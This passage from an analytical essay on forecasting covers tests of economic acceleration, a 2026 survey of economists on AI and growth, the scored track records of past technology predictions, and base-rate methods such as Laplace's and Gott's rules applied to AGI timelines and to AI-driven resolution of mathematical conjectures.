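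Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with American data, mostly from the decades after the Second World War. Productivity and wages should grow faster and faster, capital goods should become rapidly cheaper, and the stock of capital should rise relative to output. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of all capital should also rise. The data contradicted the first four predictions. The last two trends were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that they would take about a century or more to run their course. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* takes Nordhaus's conclusion that the singularity is "not near" to mean that it will not come before 2100.

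Nordhaus published the final version of his paper in 2021, before today's AI systems existed. More recent productivity figures show no dramatic change. Total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labor and capital cannot explain, grew by about 1% a year in the United States over the five years to 2025.

These tests have an advantage over extrapolation because they check a particular mechanism and could have come out the other way. But they depend on the assumption that computers' ability to replace workers stays fixed while computing gets cheaper. AI researchers aim to change that ability directly. If machines went from poor to good substitutes for workers within a decade, data from before the change could look ordinary. The tests are good evidence that cheaper computing had not started an acceleration by the 2010s, but they provide only weak evidence about the rest of the century.

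### Economists asked to assume rapid progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey on how AI would affect the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute questioned 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. Participants forecast economic growth without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, and then again assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030.

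In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It can compress years of research into months or days and outperform every freelance software engineer, while robots can assist in any home or factory. The scenarios included an ability only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. They described what AI could do, and the survey noted that businesses might take longer to adopt it. Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%.

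The table gives each group's median forecast for yearly growth in total US output.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Accurate forecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economy had grown by 2.4% a year over the previous five years. Even when economists assumed rapid progress, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s was only 1.1 points higher, at 3.5%, which is below the 4.1% average of 1951–73. By 2050, the economy would be about 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in their overall forecast.

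Comparing these forecasts with recent growth understates how much economists expected from AI, because official and private forecasters mostly expect growth to slow as the population ages. Two long-range projections put growth at 1.3% and 1.6% for the late 2040s, so growth of 3.5% would be about two percentage points higher. The population grew faster during the postwar boom, so growth per person in the rapid scenario could exceed the 1951–73 average.

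Economists were also much less certain about the rapid scenario. Their median 10th and 90th percentiles for growth in 2045–49 were 1% and 7%. The AI experts' were 2.3% and 9.3%, and a few of them expected growth well above 10%. By contrast, a review by Epoch AI gave explosive growth about a 50% chance by 2100 if AI becomes able to replace human labor broadly. The economists' range includes growth three times as fast as today's, but explosive growth of 30% a year is far above it.

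Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and the economists who took part were younger and less cited than those invited. Adjusting for experience and location made little difference to the results. Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and much less because they had different views of how fast AI would improve. Better forecasts of AI capabilities would therefore leave most of this disagreement unresolved.

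Economists most often cited slow adoption to explain why growth would change so little. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. This is a good reason to expect modest growth before 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when businesses would have had more than 15 years to adopt machines that can do most jobs. If slow adoption were the main obstacle, growth should pick up as more businesses use the machines. Yet the economists' median forecast for the rapid scenario rises by only 0.2 points between the two periods. Some of them also expected shortages of energy and chips, an aging population or social unrest to limit growth, and these could last much longer. Unless these obstacles explain the small rise, the economists seem to have based their long-range forecasts more on the modern average than on the scenario they were asked to imagine.

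## How past technology predictions scored

Economists have only a few past changes in growth to learn from. Predictions about particular inventions are far more common, and the dates for many of them have passed. Researchers who scored some of these predictions found hit rates from 3% to 76%, and much of that range comes from differences in how they scored them.

The best-known set of past technology predictions is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Eight experts judged these predictions for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002). *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored 81 predictions from the 1990s about military equipment in 2020. *An examination of factors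 affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau et al., 2013) checked predictions that gave a year for a technological event.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reports how Arb Research, a small consultancy, scored predictions in the nonfiction of three science fiction writers. He picked the writers because they were famous for their stories and not for good forecasts. Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, graded professional futurists from a list on Wikipedia.

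| Predictions | Scored by | Years ahead | Correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 100 innovations by 2000 | Albright | 33 | about 45% |
| 81 military technologies by 2020 | Kott and Perconti | 20–29 | 76% |
| Dated technological events | Fye and colleagues | 1–10 | 38–39% |
| Dated technological events | Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | 14% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | Arb Research | 30 or more | 47% |
| Isaac Asimov | Arb Research | 30 or more | 44% |
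| Robert Heinlein | Arb Research | 30 or more | 32% |
| Patrick Dixon | Luu | various | 10% |
| Ray Kurzweil | Luu | various | 7% |
| Michio Kaku | Luu | various | 3% |

### What counts as a hit

Fye and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon from the predicted date. A ten-year prediction had to come true within three years of its date, and a 20-year prediction within six. Longer forecasts did much worse despite the wider margin. The study also excluded horizons beyond 20 years, so the 14% figure does not measure the accuracy of 30-year forecasts like those in the other studies.

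Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as correct if the technology existed by 2020, either as a tested prototype in any technologically developed country or as a product on sale. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that a certain drone would exist by 2020, and a company began selling it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would call that a success. Fye and colleagues would call it a failure, because the drone came nine years before the earliest date they would accept. This difference in criteria probably explains much of the gap between 76% and 14%. It also fits the impression in the forum post *Futurism's Track Record* that past futurists were much better at judging what would be possible than when.

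Kott and Perconti's ten judges, all senior scientists working for the US Army, could give partial credit, and 76% is the average credit. The success rate is 73% if we count only the 59 of 81 predictions that earned more than half credit, and 89% if we count every prediction that pointed toward a promising line of research, as Kott and Perconti also did. The list included two opposite predictions, so one of them was bound to be right. Ralph Peters's novel *The War in 2020* put an electromagnetic gun on a flying gunship, while the defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon expected no such guns on aircraft or ground vehicles.

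Kott and Perconti made the scoring harder on the forecasters by removing hedges from the forecasts, so that "X may be available by 2020 if research goes well" became "X will be available by 2020."

Under Albright's scale, a prediction could count as accurate even when half the judges thought it hadn't happened yet, as Muehlhauser (2016) describes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Judges rated each prediction from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (an absurdity), with 3 meaning that it hadn't happened yet. An average of 2 or lower counted as accurate. A prediction therefore passed if four of the eight judges gave it a 1 and the other four gave it a 3.

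### Vague claims and generous graders

Many old predictions are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected reliable weather forecasts to be in use between 1972 and 1988. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, asks how accurate a forecast has to be to count as reliable. Forecasters in 1964 also expected a central store of data "with wide access" by 1991, which came true only if "wide" means thousands of users rather than a billion.

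Forecasts can be hard to score even when they give exact numbers. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000, and the true figure was about 370, an error of only 3%. But the level in 1972 was already about 327, so the forecast overestimated the rise by nearly a quarter, predicting 53 parts per million when the actual rise was 43.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's score depends heavily on who grades his predictions. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, wrote that 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions had come true and another 12 were essentially correct, a success rate of 86%. Dan Luu went through the Wikipedia list that Diamandis cited and found 4 correct out of 59, or 7%. Luu counts near misses as misses and excludes claims that something "may" happen, since these can never be wrong.

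Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, recruited volunteers to grade 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019. About 12% of their votes were "true" and 52% were "false". Luu objects that volunteers skipped predictions as they chose, so pooling the votes gives some predictions more weight than others. When Luu averaged the votes on each prediction instead, only 3 of the 105 came out as true, and the share that came out as clearly false fell to 30% (32 predictions). Averaging puts predictions that split the volunteers in the middle of the scale, which makes both clear successes and clear failures look rarer than the graders thought.

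Arb's scores for the three writers leave out predictions that it marked as ambiguous or near misses. If those count as misses, Asimov's rate falls from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40% and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%. Luu found other generous scoring, including a passage of open questions about computers in sport that Arb had counted as a correct prediction. Arb also scored some predictions too harshly. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that we would have space travel in much less than fifty years. A reader of Karnofsky's essay pointed out that Arb marked this wrong, even though people were orbiting the Earth by 1961.

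Most of the writers' predictions had no date. Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions, so many of the "30 or more" years in the table are guesses.

### Is 45% a good score?

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 to arrive by 2000, which would make them hugely overconfident. Their second list is evidence against a milder reading, that they thought each innovation merely had a good chance. It contained 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted odds between 5 to 1 against and 5 to 1 in favor. Since 5 to 1 in favor is a probability of 83%, they seem to have put everything on the main list above 83%, though they may have mentioned the odds in passing without working out what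 they implied.

Karnofsky agrees that past futurists were overconfident but thinks they could still have had something useful to say. Someone who is right about half the time on detailed, surprising claims about the world 30 or 50 years later knows something, even if they should have sounded less sure. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road.

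To check whether the writers had scored well only by making easy predictions, Arb rated the difficulty of each one. On the hard ones, Clarke got 14 right out of 24, Asimov 10 out of 21 and Heinlein 1 out of 17. Asimov did best on hard technology predictions that had a definite date, with 5 right out of 6, but a sample that small is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The raters also already knew how things had turned out, which may have made a prediction such as a phone with a readable screen seem easier or harder than it was.

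Muehlhauser looked for the same kind of evidence and found much less. The existing studies were hard to learn from, so he commissioned another from Carie Mullins, who had worked on the paper by Fye and colleagues, but its results were hard to learn from too. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and few had reason to think anyone would check their predictions. Most importantly, scorers had no baseline, such as a poll of educated people from the same year or a straight line drawn through the data. Kahn and Wiener's score of 45% is impressive if such a poll would have got 20% of their list right, but if it would have got 60%, their expertise made their predictions less accurate.

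Kott and Perconti cite a small study of forecasts about mental health care. In 1981, researchers listed 18 possible developments, nine that experts expected within 30 years and nine that they did not. Thirteen of the 18 judgments proved right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the experts probably knew something. But chance is a weak baseline, since any nurse or hospital manager would have had opinions about some of those developments.

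Karnofsky's evidence shows that people can make some true predictions about technology several decades ahead. It doesn't give us a base rate for the next prediction, because a forecaster's hit rate depends heavily on which claims they choose to make. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of the public bets that Luu counts, mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims. A forecaster who does this will have an excellent record but will never predict a major change early.

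These hit rates also leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their work, and one shared by most of the literature. For a defense ministry or anyone else trying to foresee a transformative technology, missing one important invention could matter more than wrongly predicting fifty minor ones.

Karnofsky also expects today's forecasts of transformative AI to do better than the science fiction writers did, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them and stated their probabilities. Luu replies that stated probabilities help only when they come from real knowledge of the subject, and that some of these forecasts depend on a crucial number that somebody guessed.

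### Computing and everything else

The most consistent finding is that people predicted information technology better than other technology. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in each other field. The forecasts the panel rated highly included cheap worldwide communication and "pervasive business use of computers". It gave low ratings to human hibernation and digging mines with nuclear explosives.

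Kott and Perconti found a smaller gap of the same kind. Predictions about sensors averaged 0.95, those about cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, and those about weapons that fire at visible targets 0.50. Overall, predictions about information technologies scored 0.87 and those about physical technologies 0.65. A difference this large would arise by chance between 0.4% and 3.5% of the time, depending on whether half-right predictions count as successes.

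Albright suggested that by 1967 computers and communications had been improving steadily and getting cheaper, so forecasters had a reliable trend to follow. That is plausible, but we can't rule out that the computing predictions were simply easier, since businesses were already buying computers in 1967, while no one had yet put a human into hibernation.

Kurzweil, Kaku and Dixon all wrote a great deal about computing and knew that computers would improve, but they expected too much from that improvement. Around 2000, many futurists assumed that every useful property of a computer would keep doubling every 18 months. Engineers already expected chips to stop getting faster at the old pace, and Luu recalls that undergraduate courses taught this at the time. Dixon correctly predicted that phone lines would get cheaper and concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005, but people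 bought mobile phones instead.

For comparison, Luu graded nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years of his own industry, and gave them 4.5 out of 9. Luu also admired the memos that Microsoft's leaders wrote about the internet in the 1990s, though their predictions were too loosely dated to score. Luu concludes that detailed knowledge of a field matters more than any method. This is reasonable, but Luu chose these examples from memory because they had turned out well, and many well-informed insiders were wrong, including Steve Ballmer, who said while running Microsoft that there was "no chance" of the iPhone getting significant market share.

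### Trends against experts

A few studies have compared the accuracy of trend extrapolation and expert judgment. Fye and colleagues tested nine features of each forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy, with quantitative methods beating qualitative ones. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a 2012 report by Mullins for the US Defense Department that similarly found trend methods did better than opinion on timing. The two studies come largely from the same project, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Forecasters also tend to use trends where good data exist, and those cases may be easier to predict.

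Energy costs allow a cleaner comparison of experts and models, because both can forecast the same number. In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues took six energy technologies on which researchers had earlier surveyed experts, and compared the experts' forecasts for 2019 with what simple models would have predicted. The models were more accurate overall, but both sets of forecasts underestimated progress in almost every technology.

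One of the models assumes that costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Another, called Wright's law, ties cost to experience:

cost = *a* × (total ever produced)<sup>−*b*</sup>

If *b* is 0.32, the cost falls by 20% each time total production doubles, which is roughly the historical rate for solar panels. When total production grows by 40% a year, Wright's law gives a cost decline of about 10% a year. The two models therefore give the same forecast as long as production grows at a steady rate, and differ only when that growth speeds up or slows down.

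Using Wright's law to forecast costs therefore requires a forecast of production, and official forecasts of solar production were far too low. In 2010, when the world had about 40 gigawatts of solar power, the International Energy Agency's main scenario had capacity reaching 180 gigawatts in 2024. The world passed that level in early 2015 and had around 2,000 gigawatts by 2024. Under the 20% rule, growth from 40 to 180 gigawatts would cut costs by 38%, and growth to 2,000 gigawatts would cut them by 72%. The actual fall in panel prices was larger still. The agency's main scenario showed new installations leveling off year after year, but they kept rising. Governments and companies used the scenarios as forecasts, although the agency has said that they only show where stated policies would lead. Von Foerster and colleagues defended their population curve in the same way.

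Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020, from the large models that climate researchers use. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, or 23% over the decade, and no projection was above 6% a year. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year, or 80% over the decade. Many of the models included a minimum cost for solar power, much like the proposed limits on life expectancy, and actual costs fell below it.

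The choice of data window would have mattered a good deal. Someone who looked only at the years from about 2004 to 2008, when silicon was scarce, would have seen almost no fall in the price of solar panels. The record since 1980 showed costs falling by about 10% a year, and continuing that rate from 2010 would have given a fall of 65% by 2020. That is less than the actual fall, but closer to it than any of the 2,905 projections. Way and colleagues then forecast later costs as ranges, using a method that builds on Farmer and Lafond's error formula.

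### Nuclear power

People who trust trends like to cite solar power, but they do so knowing how it turned out. In the 1960s, nuclear power looked at least as promising. Muehlhauser quotes a 1967 forecast that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from a planned 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The forecast almost certainly refers to nuclear power, since the six member countries already had many times 3,700 megawatts of other power stations.

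In 2000 those six countries had about 90 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, a quarter of the forecast. The forecast implied growth of 17% a year for 30 years, but actual growth from the planned starting point was about 11% a year. Forecasts for the whole world were further off. In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency expected at least 3,600 gigawatts by 2000, around ten times what the world had.

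Jessica Lovering and colleagues found that the cost of building American reactors, per unit of capacity, fell steeply from the first demonstration plants until about 1967, then more than doubled for reactors begun over the next five years. A forecaster in 1967 who fitted a line to the costs of every American reactor built so far would have projected that costs would keep falling. But those reactors covered little more than a decade, and many were prototypes or plants that manufacturers had sold at a loss to win customers.

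With hindsight, I think solar broadly belonged with electronics and nuclear with bridges and railways, because solar panels are small and factories make them by the million, while builders put up reactors one at a time on separate sites. Someone could have made this argument about reference classes in 1967, but not from the cost figures alone.

### Political change over 25 years

Technology forecasters almost never gave probabilities, so we can't check whether they were as confident as they should have been. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probabilities from political experts, and his early results led to the common claim that expert accuracy falls toward chance after about five years. Muehlhauser points out that the drop was smaller than people tend to think, and that most of the "long-term" forecasts looked only three to five years ahead.

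In 1988 and 1997, experts estimated the chance that certain events would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the longer-range forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. The events were rare in any one year, such as a country getting nuclear weapons or a border moving. Small yearly risks add up, so a steady risk of 1% a year becomes a chance of about 5% over five years, 10% over ten and 22% over 25.

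With rare events, a forecaster can get a good score just by giving every case the base rate. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and what happened, so zero is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25. If 5 countries out of 100 will change, giving each a 5% chance scores 0.048. A specialist can beat that only by knowing which countries are more likely to change. Someone who gives the right five a 40% chance and the others 3% scores 0.019.

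Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat generalists at predicting which countries would get the bomb, but specialists on borders did no better than generalists. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on the subjects where expertise had given no advantage in the shorter forecasts. One likely reason is that a weapons program takes many years and leaves traces that specialists can recognize, whereas a state can break up quickly after decades of apparent stability. Someone in 1988 who calculated a base rate from the previous 40 years would have found almost no changes to European borders, yet the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia all broke up within five years.

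The specialists' advantage in forecasting nuclear proliferation depends on a handful of countries. Tetlock and colleagues tested how fragile it was by rescoring the forecasts against hypothetical histories. The advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

### How far back the forecasters looked

We can't tell from these hit rates which data window works best. The scorers sorted predictions by field, method, difficulty, author and horizon, but not by how many years of history the forecaster had used, and most forecasters never gave that number. The remaining evidence is a set of individual cases, nearly all of which Luu or someone else noticed after the forecast had failed.

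Dixon, the most accurate of the futurists Luu could score, said he relied on trends from the previous 20 to 30 years. Alvin Toffler looked back much further in his 1970 book *Future Shock*. He pointed out that people had traveled at 100 miles an hour in the 1880s, 400 in 1938, 800 in 1958, and then far faster in rockets, and he invited readers to continue the series. Airliners today are no faster than they were in 1970.

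According to Luu, Kurzweil's chart of computing power combined many data points from the era of silicon chips with a single much earlier one, from a time when computers used different technology and improved at a different rate. Luu thinks the curve fitted to these points was a cubic. The early point pulled the curve's left end down, and a cubic that bends that way on the left tends to rise steeply on the right, so this single point helped produce a forecast of accelerating progress in the next century.

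In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy had grown by a few days a year in the eighteenth century and a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth, was now growing by almost half a year every year, and within a decade would grow by more than a year every year. World life expectancy was rising by about 0.3 years a year, and much of that came from poor countries catching up. Oeppen and Vaupel's record of the country with the highest life expectancy each year, which goes back to 1840, showed no acceleration. Both Kurzweil's data and theirs covered long periods, so his forecast failed because of the series he chose and the curve he drew through it.

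Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, report a trend in small arms that has held for 800 years, from bows to assault rifles. They found it by searching for a combined measure of performance that would change in a regular way over the whole period. Because they chose the measure to fit past weapons, it needs to be tested on the weapons that armies adopt next.

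## What AI has been compared with

Nobody has yet built an AI that can do everything people can, and the hit rates of past futurists don't give the odds for any one invention, so a forecaster who wants a base rate for such an AI has to take it from something else. Forecasters have compared it with long-running scientific goals, the industrial revolution, unsolved problems in mathematics, and the effect of human beings on other animals. They use some of these comparisons to estimate when such an AI will arrive and others to estimate what it will do.

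### Laplace's rule

In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that before any trials, every chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After *n* trials with the same result, his rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next trial has a different result.

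Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research began as a field in 1956, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. The rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

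Davidson thought Laplace's rule of succession gave too high a probability of AGI, because it starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year. Someone who used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. That figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with one-month trials.

Davidson's remedy was to keep the method but replace the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, *p*, based on comparable research goals. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then 1/*N*, where

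*N* = 1/*p* + *n*

Setting *p* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. (Another setting controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, but reasonable changes to it make little difference.) The chance that the next trial fails is (*N* − 1)/*N*, and each failure adds one to *N*. The chance of *h* failures in a row is therefore

(*N* − 1)/*N* × *N*/(*N* + 1) × … × (*N* + *h* − 2)/(*N* + *h* − 1)

Nearly everything cancels, leaving (*N* − 1)/(*N* + *h* − 1). Subtracting this from one gives the chance of success within *h* trials:

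chance of success = *h*/(*N* + *h* − 1)

Suppose we want to estimate, at the start of 2021, the chance of AGI within 15 years. There have been 65 years of failure, counting 1956. If *p* is 1/2, *N* is 67 and the chance is 15/81, or 18.5%. The next table gives the results for other values of *p*, and for counting failures from 12,000 years ago.

| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 12,000 years ago |
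|---|---:|---:|
| 1/2 | 18.5% | 0.12% |
| 1/100 | 8.4% | 0.12% |
| 1/300 | 4.0% | 0.12% |
| 1/1000 | 1.4% | 0.12% |

With the early start, the first-trial probability hardly matters, because 12,000 failures outweigh any of these starting beliefs. The early start has some justification, since people have always looked for ways to save labor. Davidson considered a start date of 5000 BCE for this reason, but objected to counting every year equally because technology advanced so slowly in ancient times.

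Davidson therefore weighted each year by world population, by world economic growth or by the growth of French income per person. The roughly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as only 168, 220 or 139 modern years. If *p* is 1/300, including these weighted years lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to about 3%. Counting every year equally would lower it to 0.2%. Weighting the years therefore makes the choice of start date matter much less.

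### Davidson's reference classes

Davidson used reference classes to choose the first-trial probability, *p*. The class he trusted most was ambitious technologies that an established scientific field is openly trying to build. He listed 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years. A list of successes leaves out goals that scientists never reached, so his cautious estimate gives such a field a 25% chance of succeeding within a century, which corresponds to a *p* of about 1/300. A more optimistic estimate, a 50% chance within 50 years, corresponds to a *p* of 1/50.

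Technologies that transform work and society are much rarer. Davidson assumed there had been two. Spread evenly over 12,000 years, they would give an annual probability of about 1 in 6,000, but he again gave more weight to years of faster progress and arrived at 1 in 130. This is an upper limit for *p*, because AGI is only one of the things that could transform society.

Davidson also checked that the method would not predict too many revolutions at once. He supposed that scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies. He expected fewer than one in twenty of them to arrive within a decade, and from this he concluded that *p* should be below about 1/100.

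Famous mathematical conjectures provided the best data. Mathematicians resolved about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year. But Davidson considered them the least informative class because he doubted that building AGI is much like proving a theorem.

He settled on a *p* of about 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and called all these arguments fairly weak. A *p* of 1/300 means even odds of success within the first 299 years of research.

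### Counting research or computing instead of years

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. In another version of the model, a trial is a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done. Davidson set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same forecast as before. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so AI had more trials each year and its forecast rose.

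A third version counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing anyone has used to develop an AI system. To connect this with the research version, Davidson used an OpenAI study of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same performance 44-fold, or by more than five halvings, while the total amount of research roughly doubled. He therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing. If one doubling of each were equivalent, his computing-based forecasts would be nearly twice as high.

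This version also needs a forecast of spending. Davidson assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036 in his cautious case and $100 billion in his bolder one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million.

| What counts as a trial | Low *p* | Central *p* | High *p* | High *p*, counting from 2000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
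| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036. The last column starts in 2000 because that is roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. He combined the versions, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at a central estimate of 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%). His central estimate for 2100 was 20% (range 5% to 35%).

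A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's explanation of Davidson's model, objected that AI research has no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson argues that the trials need not be real. He cares about the spread of probability over how much time or effort AGI might take, and other models with similar inputs give similar spreads. He tested some models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. These gave a much lower chance of success in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

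A more serious limitation is that the model's only evidence is whether AGI exists yet. With years as trials and a *p* of 1/300, the chance of AGI in the following year was 0.275% at the end of 2020 and 0.271% five years later. AI improved enormously over those five years, but they entered the model only as five more failed trials. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI is to AGI, intending his result as a starting point that other evidence would change. By 2026, that other evidence matters far more than the starting point.

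### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed an even simpler method, which uses only how long something has lasted. He thought of it at the Berlin Wall in 1969, as Caves retells in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. Gott assumed that his visit came at no special time, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. The Wall was eight years old, so Gott gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

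Under Gott's rule, the chance that something lasts for at least another *Y* times its present age is 1/(1 + *Y*). If researchers have pursued a goal for *n* years without success, the rule gives them a chance of *h*/(*n* + *h*) of reaching it within the next *h* years. This is Davidson's formula with *p* set to 1, so it gives a slightly higher chance than Laplace's rule.

Counting from 1956 gives a probability of 15/80, or 18.8%, that AGI arrives within 15 years of 2021. Counting from 12,000 years ago gives 0.12%, and from the origin of our species, about 200,000 years ago, 0.0075%. All three calculations treat the present as an ordinary moment in some longer period, and the rule doesn't specify which period to use.

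Caves (2008) explains in *Predicting future duration from present age*, a sequel to the earlier paper, why the argument fails even when the starting date is clear. Before we learn how old something is, we may be equally likely to find it at any point in its life. Once we know its age, we should rule out every shorter lifespan and judge the rest by what we know about how long such things last. If 50 minutes have passed on a parking meter that runs for exactly one hour, ten minutes remain, even if there was nothing special about when we looked.

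In *Space Longevity*, Gott defends the rule by testing it on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993. His 95% ranges for how much longer they would stay in power held in 94.55% of cases. But the rule is bound to do well on average across a large group observed on an arbitrary date, and it can still be badly wrong about a particular leader. Under the rule, an 80-year-old who has ruled for 40 years would have a 50% chance of ruling until at least age 120.

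Caves concludes that Gott's rule is reasonable only for something with no identifiable timescale of its own. AI research has several, including the growth of funding and computing. According to a comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, if the number of people interested in AI timing keeps doubling until AGI arrives, about half of them will live during the last doubling, so a typical one should expect AGI soon. Counting people instead of years makes a method that usually predicts a long wait predict a short one.

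### The conjecture class in 2026

The class that Davidson trusted least has since had a striking test. His rate for conjectures came from AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020). AI Impacts, a research group, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, recorded when mathematicians had posed and resolved them, and estimated how many stay open for a given time. The results fit a simple curve:

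share still open after *t* years = (1/2)<sup>*t*/117</sup>

On this curve, half of all conjectures are still open after 117 years, and an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved each year, however old it is. Out of 100 open conjectures, we should expect mathematicians to resolve 0.3 in six months.

In December 2026, the LessWrong forum post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. At the historical rate, resolving that many would have taken 65 years.

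The two lists differ. AI Impacts warned that people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that have been solved, and that especially hard ones may become more famous. Comparing djbinder's list with its own history avoids most of this problem. From 1992 to 2025, mathematicians resolved fewer of its problems than were resolved in those six months, and never more than four in a year. The rate in 2026 was at least 70 times the average of the previous 34 years.

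A broader set of problems also shows a large increase. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and, in October 2026, released results on 372 of them, including full solutions to 63% of the 372. Those full solutions cover about 6% of the 4,000 problems, or roughly ten years of progress at the historical rate. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

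The old rate measured how quickly human mathematicians solved the problems, which had not become easier, but AI systems were now doing much of the work. Neither a larger sample of conjectures nor a longer history would have revealed this change in advance. For the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, both AI Impacts' curve and Gott's rule gave a 0.6% chance of a resolution in 2026. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it that November with internal Claude models.

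The useful warnings that the old base rate might not hold came from progress in AI itself. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. But contest problems have known solutions, and it was not yet clear that the same systems could do research.

The base rate might have worked if it had been based on research effort instead of years, a change that also altered Davidson's forecasts. If AI multiplies the amount of mathematical work a hundredfold, a steady rate of success per unit of work would produce roughly the jump that occurred. But forecasters would have needed to know how much human work an AI's attempt is equivalent to, and nobody could have measured this before AI systems began solving such problems.

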